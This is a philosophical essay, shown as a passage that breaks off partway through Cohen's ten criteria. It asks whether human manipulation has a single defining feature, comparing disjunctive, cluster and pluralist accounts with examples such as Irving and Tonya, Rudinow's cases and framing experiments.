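# Is Manipulation One Thing or Many? Disjunctive, Cluster and Pluralist Accounts

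## What an account of manipulation has to explain

Manipulation is a way of influencing what other people think, feel or do. The word comes from the Latin *manus*, hand, and can still mean handling, as when an orthopaedist manipulates a fracture. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) dates the first recorded English use of the newer, psychological sense to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on the meaning of manipulation to the 1970s.

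Writers on manipulation mostly agree that it differs from both rational persuasion and coercion. In rational persuasion, one person (the influencer) offers another (the target) honest reasons. In coercion, the influencer leaves the target no acceptable way to refuse. These writers disagree about whether the manipulative acts that fall between the two have anything else in common.

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) opens with an example. Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. His reasons have not persuaded her, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten things he might try next, including exaggerating the advantages of X and playing down those of Y, making Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y, and nagging her. He could also make her doubt her own judgment so that she falls back on his advice, which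 is now called gaslighting. Or he could let her know that if she does Y he will sulk or stop being her friend, which is known as emotional blackmail.

These tactics work in different ways. Exaggeration gives Tonya false beliefs about her options. Gaslighting can leave those beliefs unchanged but damage her confidence in her ability to judge her options. The threat to sulk changes the options themselves, since she can no longer do Y and keep Irving's friendship, and she may fully understand this. Nagging may give her no new information after the first request. Cohen's longer list includes leading questions, ambiguous language, flattery, temptation and elaborate plots in which the target has a set part to play.

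Not everyone will count every item as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that making Tonya feel guilty about Y may not be manipulative if Y is seriously immoral. A good theory might also give people reason to change their minds about one or two cases. But a theory that excluded most of the ten would not be a theory of manipulation.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

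Two questions about manipulation are easy to confuse. The identification question is how to tell manipulative influences from other influences. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong, and what makes it wrong when it is.

In a variant of the story, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who uses one of the ten tactics to get the location out of her. It seems clear that he manipulates her, and it also seems that he is right to. Anyone who defines manipulation as wrongful influence has to deny one of these claims. Most philosophers avoid such definitions. Allen Wood, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this point, argues that moral debate goes better when a word like "manipulation" picks out facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it. Manipulation may still always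 be *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always something wrong with it, even if saving a city outweighs that wrong.

The two answers still constrain each other. Someone who counts every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and who also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that people may influence each other only by rational persuasion. Few would accept that. But a unified answer to one question does not guarantee a unified answer to the other. All manipulation might share a single feature and yet be wrong for different reasons in different cases. Manipulation might also be a varied collection of tactics that all wrong their targets in the same way.

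### Conditions and counterexamples

The traditional way to answer the identification question is to state necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is a feature that every case of manipulation must have. A sufficient condition is a feature, or set of features, that is enough to make an influence manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives everyday examples. Water and oxygen are necessary for human life but not sufficient for it. Being born within the sound of Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney, on the traditional definition. A classical definition of manipulation would likewise need to identify a feature, or set of features, that all cases of manipulation have and nothing else has.

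A counterexample is a case that a definition classifies wrongly. It can show that a proposed feature of manipulation is either not sufficient or not necessary. One proposal is that manipulation is any influence that works by a route other than the target's reasoning. Cohen's counterexample is a candidate who dresses smartly for a job interview. The clothes do not work through the interviewer's reasoning, but people would not normally think of the candidate as manipulative, so the feature is not sufficient. To show that a feature is not necessary, a critic needs a clear case of manipulation that lacks it.

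A theory's defender can answer a counterexample by disputing the verdict about the case, or by refining the theory's defining feature until the case no longer applies. Cohen, who finds fault with every leading definition, grants that a theory in this area can fail to supply exact necessary and sufficient conditions without being refuted, because some vagueness is normal in accounts of social life. Misclassifying a whole class of familiar tactics therefore counts much more heavily against a theory than misclassifying one odd borderline case.

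### Reason, trickery and pressure

The most popular single-feature idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what the target does without engaging the target's deliberation. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked the way people imagine. On a strict reading, none of Irving's ten tactics qualifies, because Tonya deliberates throughout. Some theorists loosen the idea to hidden influence. This covers misdirection and the framing of choices but seems to exclude the guilt trip, since its target often knows exactly what the influencer wants.

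Other theorists start from trickery, meaning influence that leads the target into a faulty belief, emotion, desire or pattern of attention. Deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a belief. This account explains exaggeration, gaslighting and undeserved guilt well, but it has more difficulty with emotional blackmail. If Irving really will sulk, then Tonya's belief that he will is true and her wish to keep his friendship may be entirely reasonable, so it is difficult to find anything faulty in her mind.

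On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusing less appealing by adding some penalty that falls short of coercion. This easily covers emotional blackmail, and it also fits nagging and peer pressure. It doesn't cover exaggeration, because when Irving oversells X, he misdescribes the drawbacks of Y without adding any. Few people have offered pressure as a complete theory of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of those who write about it hold only that it is one way to manipulate among others.

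Trickery and pressure cover most of the list. They seem quite different, and an influencer can use either without the other, so it is puzzling that one word covers both. Noggle, Michael Klenk and Massimo Renzo have each proposed a deeper feature that would explain this, but there may be no such feature.

### Wittgenstein on games

The best-known argument for taking that possibility seriously is in sections 66 and 67 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophische Untersuchungen* (*Philosophical Investigations*, 1953). Wittgenstein argues that board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests can all be called "games" without sharing any one feature. He urges readers to check the cases instead of assuming that there is a common feature: "don't think, but look!" Ball games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it again is not trying to beat anyone, and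 patience has only one player. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different kinds. Singing and dancing games are entertaining but lack most of the other features.

Wittgenstein thought that if we look for what all games have in common, we find only a network of similarities that overlap and criss-cross. He called these similarities family resemblances, because build, features, eye colour and gait overlap in the same way among relatives. He thought the concept of number works like that of a game, and compared it to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres, none of which has to run the whole length.

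McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, points out that one thing can resemble a second in one respect, and the second can resemble a third in another, while the first and third do not resemble each other. Irving's tactics seem to fit this pattern. Exaggeration and gaslighting both leave Tonya with a false belief, the first about her options and the second about herself. Gaslighting resembles another tactic, "negging", in which Irving makes Tonya feel bad about herself and presents choosing Y as confirmation of that feeling; both lower her opinion of herself. Negging resembles the threat to sulk, since both make Y painful to choose. Exaggeration and the threat to sulk have no obvious link, except that Irving uses both to try to get his way.

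That exception does not damage the argument. Wittgenstein used games to illustrate his claim that the varieties of language share no single feature that explains why we call them all "language". He could allow that they have features in common, as long as those features don't explain the shared name. Every manipulation is an influence, for example, but so is every honest argument, so being an influence doesn't explain why we call something "manipulation".

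Wittgenstein's example of games is famous but disputed. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, follows rules that forbid carrying it there by hand, and accepts those rules because they make golf possible. Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, treat this definition as a successful reply to Wittgenstein. *On the Concept of a Game* (2011) argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Whoever is right, the result does not automatically carry over to manipulation, because Wittgenstein's advice to look and see whether the cases have anything in common applies to each concept separately.

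McGinn also objects to the family resemblance metaphor itself, which gives some encouragement to those who hope to find a single feature common to all manipulation. Members of a real family are united by shared inheritance, even if comparing their faces wouldn't reveal it. Exaggeration and sulking might likewise look unrelated but depend on the same kind of lapse in the target, or the same attitude in the influencer.

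### Four positions

A unified account has the form *an influence is manipulation if and only if it has feature F*, where F also explains why the influence counts as manipulation. Clear cases of manipulation that lack F count against the account, as do innocent influences that have F. The account can also fail if its defenders stretch F so far that one must already know which influences are manipulative in order to apply it. Isolated counterexamples matter less. Hurka and Tasioulas hold that Suits's definition of games could survive a few if it picked out something unified, philosophically interesting and close to what people mean by "game", and a theorist of manipulation can make the same argument. They also hold that a single explanation of why skill in games is good requires a single account of what games are. By the same reasoning, a single explanation of why manipulation is wrong would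 require a single account of what manipulation is.

The disjunctive account replaces F with a list: *an influence is manipulation if and only if it is A or B or C*, where the alternatives need have nothing else in common. An early example is Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, whose alternatives are deception and playing on a supposed weakness. An act of manipulation that fits none of the alternatives is a counterexample, but a defender can always add another "or", and a theory that is so easy to repair explains little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007) advises against list-like definitions wherever they are avoidable. Without a principle behind it, a list doesn't explain why its members are on it or help us decide the next case. Wittgenstein considered the suggestion that the common element is the disjunction of all the common properties, and replied that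 this was playing with a word. A disjunctive account is therefore worse than any theory that covers the same cases and shows why A, B and C belong together. If there is no such theory, the objection mostly fails, because there may be nothing to report beyond the list.

On a cluster account, *an influence is manipulation to the extent that it meets enough of the criteria C1 to Cn, none of which it must meet*. Cases can then be more or less typical. Cohen defends a theory of this type. A cluster account can be hard to tell apart from a long disjunctive definition, and sometimes the two are equivalent. If any two of three criteria are enough, the account amounts to "A and B, or A and C, or B and C". With ten criteria and a threshold of five, the equivalent list has 252 entries. The cluster account becomes a separate position when its defenders decline to fix a threshold, as Wittgenstein did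 for games in section 68 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he insisted that the concept need not be a sum of sub-concepts with a closed boundary.

A cluster account would be most damaged if one criterion turned out to be present in every clear case of manipulation and to explain why the others are present, since the others would then be mere symptoms. The account also risks being empty, because almost anything resembles almost anything else in some respect. Its defenders have to say which resemblances count, and why a robber's threat is coercion rather than manipulation even though it may share several of them with emotional blackmail.

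The last position does without a single definition. Its schema is *"manipulation" covers M1, M2 and M3; study each separately, or draw whatever boundary the task requires*. Some who hold it think that no definition is possible, and others think only that their work needn't wait for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this position with cluster accounts as "non-definitional", but a cluster theorist still believes in one concept with blurred edges, whereas a pluralist may believe in several. Wittgenstein's analogy for working without a definition is that people could measure in paces before anyone stipulated that a pace is 75 centimetres, and the stipulation is useful only for some purposes.

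Variety alone does not establish pluralism, because a word's different senses can be connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this in its discussion of art. River banks and savings banks share a name by accident, while Socrates and his diet are both healthy in different but connected senses. A pluralist about manipulation has to show that misleading people and pressuring them are more like the two banks. Practical pluralists, who set the general word aside, face a different problem. They must still decide which influences deserve scrutiny, and they have not abandoned the idea of manipulation if they rely on it to decide.

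## Definitions that join several mechanisms with "or"

Disjunctive accounts treat manipulative tactics as being as varied as they appear. A small model of Tonya's choice shows why someone might hold this view. Suppose she chooses whichever option she values more, and she values Y at 10 and X at 6. To get her to choose X, Irving has to close a gap of 4. Suppose also that Y's value of 10 is made up of benefits worth 13 minus a drawback worth 3 that she already knows about.

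Irving could lie about the benefits. If Tonya comes to think they are worth only 8, she rates Y at 5 and chooses X. Y is still worth 10 to her, and she would go back to it if she found out the truth.

He could also keep steering the conversation back to the drawback without saying anything false. If she comes to give the drawback two and a half times as much weight, it takes off 7.5 points instead of 3. She then rates Y at 5.5, although she knows the same facts as before.

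A threat to sulk changes the actual value of Y. If Irving's sulking would lower it from 10 points to 5, she is right to choose X. If it would lower it only to 7, Y is still the better option and she ought to refuse. Assuming she judges the effect of the sulking correctly, the smaller threat works only if she gives in against her own judgment of what is best. Philosophers call this akrasia, and Noggle makes it central to his account of pressure.

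| What Irving does | What changes | How Tonya rates Y | What Y is worth to her | Is choosing X a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about the benefits | Her beliefs | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Dwells on the drawback | The weight she gives a known fact | 5.5 | 10 | Yes, if her earlier weighting was right |
| Threatens a sulk that costs 5 | Y itself | 5 | 5 | No |
| Threatens a sulk that costs 3 | Y itself | 7 | 7 | Yes |

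The remedies also differ. A friend could protect Tonya from the lie by telling her the facts. They would not help her with the drawback, because she already knows them, but a night's sleep might. Neither the facts nor sleep would help against the larger threat, because she already sees her situation accurately. Only Irving can improve it, by withdrawing the threat.

### Framing and the photocopier

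Emphasis and wording can change serious choices even when nobody lies or threatens. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that out of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five, and that the figures for radiation are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same figures as deaths, with 10 patients dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Of those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The doctors were no less affected by the wording than the patients.

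The result has held up fairly well. In 2003, Annette Moxey and colleagues reviewed 40 experiments on the wording of health information and found that people chose surgery about one and a half times as often when the figures described survival rather than death. The effect was less convincing in the better studies and in those that looked at real decisions.

A surgeon who quotes survival rates rather than mortality rates to get a patient's consent tells no lie and adds no penalty for refusing. It is also harder to say what the surgeon distorts than it was in the model, where a lie about Y moves Tonya's estimate away from a true value. Neither survival nor mortality is the single correct way to describe an operation, and the patient may never have had a settled view about how to weigh early deaths against later ones.

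Surgeons have to use only one description or put one first. Some defenders of "nudges" (subtle, non-coercive changes to how a choice is presented) infer that deliberately picking one description isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a reply to this. Passengers on a crowded subway train are bound to bump into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

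In the photocopier experiment that Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported in 1978, an experimenter approached people who were about to use a copier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make some copies"). When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one. With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed with the real one. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people grant small favours almost automatically if the request has the right form, but attend to its content when more is at stake.

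Cohen uses the small request as an example of manipulation without deception, since the speaker does have to make some copies. The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Each group that heard the small request had about 15 people, so the compliance rates of 60% and 93% represent about 9 and 14 people. When Valerie Folkes repeated part of the experiment in 1985, she found that people complied more readily with a small request if the reason was beyond the asker's control, so they must have been paying some attention to the reason.

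Cohen's argument can hold despite this, because it requires only one person who knowingly succeeds with the empty reason. A critic might still object that "because" leads the listener to expect a real reason, which would make the sentence misleading even though it is true.

### Rudinow's two definitions

Rudinow's 1978 paper contains two cases that support different conclusions. In one, a man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is already overburdened. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who report that they have talked him down and suggest keeping him overnight. The clinic admits him.

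Rudinow thinks it is obvious that Smith has manipulated both the policemen and the officer. The policemen now falsely believe that Smith is a suicide risk. But the officer heard the plan from Smith himself and may not be fooled. Smith has arranged things so that the officer can no longer refuse. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, calls the kind of influence used on the policemen psychological manipulation and the kind used on the officer situational manipulation.

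In Rudinow's other case, Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife starts to seduce him to keep him at home. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him, and she admits it at once. She hides nothing, so if this is attempted manipulation, something other than deception makes it so.

Rudinow's first definition covers both cases. Under it, someone attempts to manipulate a person if and only if they try to affect that person's behaviour through deception, pressure, or playing on a weakness they think the person has. But it is too broad, and Rudinow revises it in two places.

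The first revision concerns deception. Rudinow imagines a man at a fork in the road who sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk. He deceives them, but he does not seem to manipulate them. Rudinow's explanation is that the man uses a goal the travellers already have, whereas a manipulator tries to change the target's goals or add a new one. Todd's *Manipulation* (2013) tests this explanation with a case in which the man says that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk and that the travellers had better go to Minsk. This lie changes their goal, but on learning the truth they would probably say that he had duped them, not manipulated them.

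The second revision concerns pressure, much of which is not manipulative. A supplier who announces that prices will go up on Friday puts pressure on customers, and so does a union that threatens to strike. Rudinow therefore counts pressure only when the influencer aims it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Pressure then no longer needs its own place on the list, so the final definition lists only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

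Rudinow uses the word "supposed" because he is defining an attempt to manipulate, which depends on the weakness the influencer thinks the target has. Jones's wife has tried to manipulate him even if he is unmoved and goes to his poker game.

The definition leaves open how the weakness affects the choice. Tonya may dread disapproval so much that a sulk that would make most people 1 point worse off makes her 5 points worse off. Or the sulk may make her 3 points worse off, and her weakness is that she gives in anyway. Rudinow's wording seems to fit both cases, but she makes a worse choice than she could have only in the second.

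### Other lists

In their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King sort manipulation into three kinds by what the influencer alters. Manipulation of options changes the choices open to the target, for example by attaching a reward or a non-coercive penalty to one of them. Manipulation of information changes how the target understands those choices. Psychological manipulation, such as flattery or inducing guilt, works through mental processes other than understanding. These three kinds correspond fairly closely to the model's changes in what Y is really worth, what Tonya believes about it, and how much weight she gives to what she knows.

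Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient whose doctor will plainly be upset if he refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he takes it because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. To call this manipulation, Rudinow would have to find a weakness in the patient, and perhaps the intimidation would count. Faden, Beauchamp and King only need the doctor to have made refusal more unpleasant.

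Their category is therefore much wider than Rudinow's. It seems to include ordinary incentives, such as a payment for joining a medical trial. They hold that manipulation controls people to different degrees and that some of it leaves the target free enough to consent, so this breadth is not a serious objection to their account. Joel Feinberg and some others place manipulation on a scale of force from persuasion to coercion instead of listing mechanisms.

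Marcia Baron's 2003 paper *Manipulativeness* divides manipulation into deception, pressure to give in, and playing on people's emotions, emotional needs or weaknesses of character. Pressure is again a separate category. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Baron says a manipulative threat differs from a coercive one mainly in how easy it is to resist. A manipulative threat could therefore be aimed at someone with no particular weakness.

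Baron also suggests that the entries on her list all reflect one vice, manipulativeness, which she treats as a vice of excess in Aristotle's sense. The manipulative person goes too far in trying to influence others, does it in the wrong way, or does it to the wrong people. The opposite vice is failing to step in when one should, as when a host lets a drunken guest drive home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this vice can distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence, since coercion is also excessive. It is also excessive to press good arguments on someone who has every right to decide alone and has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome, but this does not seem to be manipulation.

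Disjunctive definitions have been popular with writers on particular professions. The entry lists three papers that follow Rudinow's approach: Tom Tomlinson's (1986) on doctors' influence over patients, Shlomo Sher's (2011) on marketing, and Mandava and Millum's on medical research. Sher counts a marketing tactic as manipulative if the marketer intends to motivate people by undermining what he believes is their normal decision-making process, either by deception or by exploiting a vulnerability he believes that process has.

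This is close to Rudinow's final definition, and like Rudinow's it depends on what the influencer believes. But the phrase about undermining normal decision-making applies to both sides of the "or". It adds something to the two alternatives only if Sher can explain it without mentioning deception or vulnerability. In that case, it is a single feature shared by all manipulative marketing, and the alternatives are just two ways of bringing it about.

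In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) discuss a Dr. Khan, whose colleague suggests using patients' respect for the medical profession to motivate them to join his study, which requires neither a lie nor a threat. Mandava and Millum argue that all manipulation disrespects people's autonomy but that only deceptive manipulation invalidates their consent. If they are right, an ethics committee has to know which kind of manipulation Dr. Khan would be using, and a list of kinds is better suited to that than a single formula.

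### Greenspan's mixed cases

Patricia Greenspan also explains manipulation in terms of coercion and deception, but she thinks it tends to combine them. In one of her examples, a psychology class conditions its behaviourist professor to move out of the corner where he likes to lecture. This resembles a threat, since he loses the students' approving looks if he goes back. It also resembles deception, because he doesn't realise they are doing it on purpose, although they haven't given him a false belief. Greenspan writes that cases like this seem to "have a foot in both" categories without fitting squarely into either.

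Her account also shows how pressure and trickery can depend on each other. Blank faces would bother the professor much less if he knew the class was staging them. He overestimates the threat because he doesn't know where it comes from. Anyone who classed the case as only pressure or only trickery would miss this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a theory that requires both deception and pressure "conjunctive", and objects that some manipulation involves only one of them. A group of teenagers may pressure a friend without deceiving him by truthfully saying that they will think less of him if he won't smoke. Someone can also misdirect a person without putting any pressure on them. A conjunctive theory would have to say that neither case is manipulation.

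This objection applies less to Greenspan than the label suggests. She says she isn't trying to spell out the conditions of manipulation, and several of her own examples have only one of the two elements. In one, members of a faculty meeting have to announce how they will vote before the secret ballot, which makes dissent harder even though everyone can see the purpose. In another, a colleague always brings up serious business just before your class, in a state of contagious agitation, and you may still be rattled even if you understood the trick long ago.

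When targets of manipulation have a complaint, she argues, it is that the manipulator has taken more than a fair share of power over their choice, by deception or by some other means. This answers the evaluation question, and the pure cases do not count against it.

They do count against a definition that uses "and". An inclusive "or" handles them, because "pressure or deception" is true of cases with either element or both. But it doesn't explain why the combination worked so well on the professor.

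### Is weakness a hidden common feature?

Rudinow's second alternative may already cover his first. People who deceive us take advantage of our trust, or of our inability to check what they say. If those are weaknesses, then all deception plays on a weakness, and Rudinow could drop the "or" and define manipulation as influence that plays on a supposed weakness.

Whether that works depends on how much "weakness" covers. Smith's admitting officer gives in because a clinic can hardly turn away a man the police have just brought down from a water tower. That looks more like a duty than a weakness. Greenspan observes that manipulators can exploit almost any virtue, including politeness, sympathy and a sense of responsibility. She describes an academic known for high standards whose colleagues put her in charge of a tenure committee because they do not want to be seen criticising the candidate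 themselves. The academic may know exactly what they are doing, and even agree with them about the candidate, and still resent being their puppet.

If high standards count as a weakness, then "weakness" means any trait an influencer can use. Even someone who offers an honest argument would then be playing on a weakness, the target's willingness to listen to reason. But if "weakness" means a real defect in judgment or self-control, the final definition no longer covers the officer or the academic. The officer was one of the cases Rudinow found beyond question.

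One response is to deny that such people are manipulated. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, does this for the kind of case Rudinow examines, in which someone manoeuvres a target into a position with very few options. Noggle prefers to call this "maneuvering" or "railroading", and compares it to herding cattle by working on their surroundings, whereas manipulation is like riding a horse, where the rider works on the animal itself.

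Cohen objects that this distinction does not match ordinary usage, and that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of influence. Rudinow's verdict on Smith gives some support to the first point. Irving's sulking is a good example of the second. He changes Tonya's situation so that she will lose a friend for the afternoon if she does Y, but he can only do this because of how she feels about him.

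Todd suggests a different common feature. A manipulator usually relies on special knowledge of the target's situation or psychology, whereas the man at the fork in the road relies only on the general fact that people trust directions. This also explains why wearing cologne on a date seems innocent. But surgeons who quote survival rates, and people who give empty reasons at photocopiers, also rely on general facts about human beings. Todd recognizes that advertisers typically do too, and thinks this may explain why someone would deny that their methods are manipulative. Anyone who thinks that the surgeon does manipulate the patient will have to find another feature that cases of manipulation share.

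### Are the lists complete?

Political examples can reveal kinds of manipulation that the lists have left out. Legislators who oppose a bill sometimes attach an amendment so unappealing that the bill's own supporters vote it down. The supporters need not be deceived, and they may be right to vote as they do. Rudinow's final definition seems to exclude this tactic, unless caring about what is in a bill counts as a weakness. Faden, Beauchamp and King can count it as manipulation of options.

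Gerrymandering is harder to fit into these lists, because a party can redraw electoral districts in its own favour without changing how anyone votes. Noggle treats it as a separate form of situational manipulation, in which the manipulators get what they want without having to change anyone's decision. A defender of any of the lists could reasonably reply that the party manipulates the electoral map rather than voters, and that a theory of how people influence each other does not have to cover maps. That reply fails for the wrecking amendment, which works by getting legislators to change their votes.

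The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a case that is a problem for these definitions. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, sets out to convince him that God does not exist, using the strongest arguments he can find. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself.

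James seems to manipulate Jacques, but he need not deceive him about the arguments, and he attaches no penalty to rejecting them. Jacques reasons well from what he believes. Jacques's view about the meaning of life could be called a weakness, but most people hold some belief that would lead them to do something drastic if they came to accept another one.

Gorin's own definition has four alternatives. All of them require the influencer to act deliberately and without coercion. Beyond that, the influencer must do one of the following:

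- believe that the target lacks sufficient reason to do the thing in question;
- believe that the target has sufficient reason, but not be motivated by that reason;
- be motivated by the target's reason, but lead the target to act for a different one;
- use means that do not reliably track reasons, such as background music chosen for its effect on the target.

James falls under the second because he is acting for the sake of the inheritance, though he may well think that Jacques has been given good reasons.

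### Is each alternative enough?

Every mechanism added to a list risks a new counterexample, because each one has to be sufficient for manipulation on its own. Most lists include deception, but Cohen argues that it is not sufficient. In Cohen's example, a stranger asks a man in a bad mood whether the street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has deceived the stranger, but he has no interest in controlling him.

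Noggle disagrees with Cohen about lies in general and counts them all as manipulative actions. Rudinow's final view allows him to agree with Cohen about the bad-tempered man, because it requires the influencer to aim at changing the target's goals, and this man doesn't care where the stranger goes. A definition that simply listed "deception" would have to count the man's deception as manipulation.

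Changing the weight that someone gives to known facts is not sufficient for manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which do not seem obviously manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new. A smoker may have been giving the danger too little weight, and the pictures may bring that weight closer to what it should be. The definition could count only changes for the worse, but the same condition could then be added to the entry for lies, since a lie makes the target's beliefs worse, and the two entries would start to look like a single entry.

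Pressure has the opposite difficulty, because the same words can belong to different categories. Cohen's example is "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" This can be an honest reminder of what the listener would lose by refusing, or manipulative pressure, or an outright threat, depending on how the two people understand each other's intentions, seriousness and vulnerability. Rudinow's "supposed weakness" captures some of this, since it concerns what the speaker is trying to exploit. The model left all of it out because it recorded only how much the listener would lose.

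The same problem affects Gorin's entries on motives. Cohen tells two versions of a story about David, who is interested in Dina's friend and hopes the friend will come to a party if Dina does. In the first, Dina runs into David and asks whether she should go. He tells her, truthfully, that she could make excellent professional contacts there. In the second, David knows Dina is interested in him, and he approaches her and gives her the same advice. Cohen thinks David manipulates Dina only in the second version, though his ulterior motive is the same in both.

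Cohen concludes that Gorin's definition gives no way to decide which of its criteria to use in a given case. But a definition joined by "or" does not require that choice, because meeting any one criterion is enough. If Cohen is right about the first conversation, it is a counterexample to the definition, because David has the ulterior motive and does not manipulate anyone. To exclude it, Gorin would have to add conditions about who started the conversation and how Dina feels about David, and neither is a mechanism of influence.

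## Manipulation as a cluster of features with no common core

Who starts a conversation and how the listener feels about the speaker can affect whether an influence seems manipulative, but they don't settle the question. Such features fit more easily into a cluster account than on a list of mechanisms, because a cluster account lets many features count towards manipulation without requiring any of them.

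### Ackerman on combinatorial vagueness

Felicia Ackerman defended an early account of this kind in *The Concept of Manipulativeness* (1995), arguing that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". A word is combinatorially vague when several features bear on whether it applies and it is unclear which combinations are enough. "Bald", by contrast, is vague because hair loss is a matter of degree.

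According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features Ackerman connects with manipulation include inhibiting rational deliberation, being unethical, deceiving, playing on non-rational impulses, shrewdness and pressure. She claims that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Pickpockets are unethical and chess champions are shrewd, but that doesn't make them manipulators. Manipulation can also lack some of these features. Teenagers who truthfully say they will think less of a friend who won't smoke deceive nobody, a surgeon who quotes only survival rates puts no pressure on the patient, and an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may be acting rightly.

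Ackerman's list is unusual in including "unethical", since most philosophers avoid building wrongness into the meaning of manipulation. She can include it without denying that the interrogator manipulates the terrorist, because his trick has other features on the list. But if "unethical" is on the list, "manipulative" can't be a wholly separate reason to condemn an influence, which is the problem Wood identified. Cohen avoids this problem by looking for a purely descriptive concept.

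Even if no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, as Ackerman claims, manipulation could still have an exact definition. The definition could, for example, require any two of three features. The case against a definition therefore also depends on the claim that no rule determines which combinations of features are sufficient.

### Why Cohen gives up on definitions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen's book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025) is by far the most sophisticated defence of the view that manipulation cannot be defined. Its opening chapter, *An Elusive Concept*, collects counterexamples to the leading definitions. These alone might show only that nobody has found the right definition yet, but Cohen also has more general reasons for thinking that the search will fail.

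One argument depends on the difference between process, meaning how an influence works, and outcome, meaning the state it leaves the target in. An influence can work by a bad process without being manipulative. Cohen cites Maimonides, who thought that a teacher must sometimes give students an inaccurate version of a hard theorem so that they can learn an easier subject that depends on it. Someone can also manipulate through a flawless process, by presenting a valid formal proof knowing that the listener will fail to follow it, be ashamed to admit this and end up confused. Nor does a good outcome rule out manipulation. A man who has done wrong ought to feel guilty, but in Cohen's view a friend who makes him feel guilty by rubbing it in may still be manipulating him.

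Cohen concludes that neither process nor outcome alone determines whether something is manipulation, and that requiring a fault in both would exclude too much. On Cohen's account, people have to switch between the two tests, and they can know when to switch only if they already have a sense of what manipulation is. This shows that two coarse tests fail, but it is weaker evidence against more refined ones. People also need some practical understanding to apply definitions of other things. Applying Suits's definition of games, for example, requires a feel for what counts as an unnecessary obstacle.

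Cohen's other general argument is about social norms. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. What counts as sufficient differs between a job interview, a marriage and an evening when a friend urges you to drop everything and come on an adventure. Cohen thinks these standards come from a vast body of conventional practice that no definition could capture.

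Variation in the standards does not prove that manipulation has no common core. Parking rules differ from city to city, but "illegal parking" can be defined simply as parking that breaks the local rules. A theorist could similarly define manipulation as influence that breaks the local norms, but would have to specify which norms. Someone who shouts an honest argument in a library breaks a local norm about influencing people without manipulating anyone. If the theorist can only answer "the norms against manipulation", the definition is circular.

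Cohen finds a more positive reason to look for a cluster by comparing manipulation with coercion. In his examples, a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to resist, but Cohen says people normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative. He therefore looks for differences other than the amount of pressure. He suggests that manipulation undermines resistance rather than overcoming it, and that a manipulator has to know something about what moves the target, while a crude threat can work on anyone. Cohen admits that such contrasts are vague or even inaccurate on their own, but he thinks an adequate account needs all of them.

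### Cohen's ten criteria

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, proposes ten criteria. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a prototypical case of manipulation. Most of the examples below come from elsewhere in his book.

1. The kind of intention. The relevant kind is an intention to work the target like a device. A manufacturer who adds a white pigment to toothpaste so that people will associate it with clean teeth has an intention of this sort. A dentist who explains how to brush does not.
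2. The intensity of the intention. One friend would quite like you to come to a party and mentions it once. Another is set on getting you there and has worked out what to say if you refuse.
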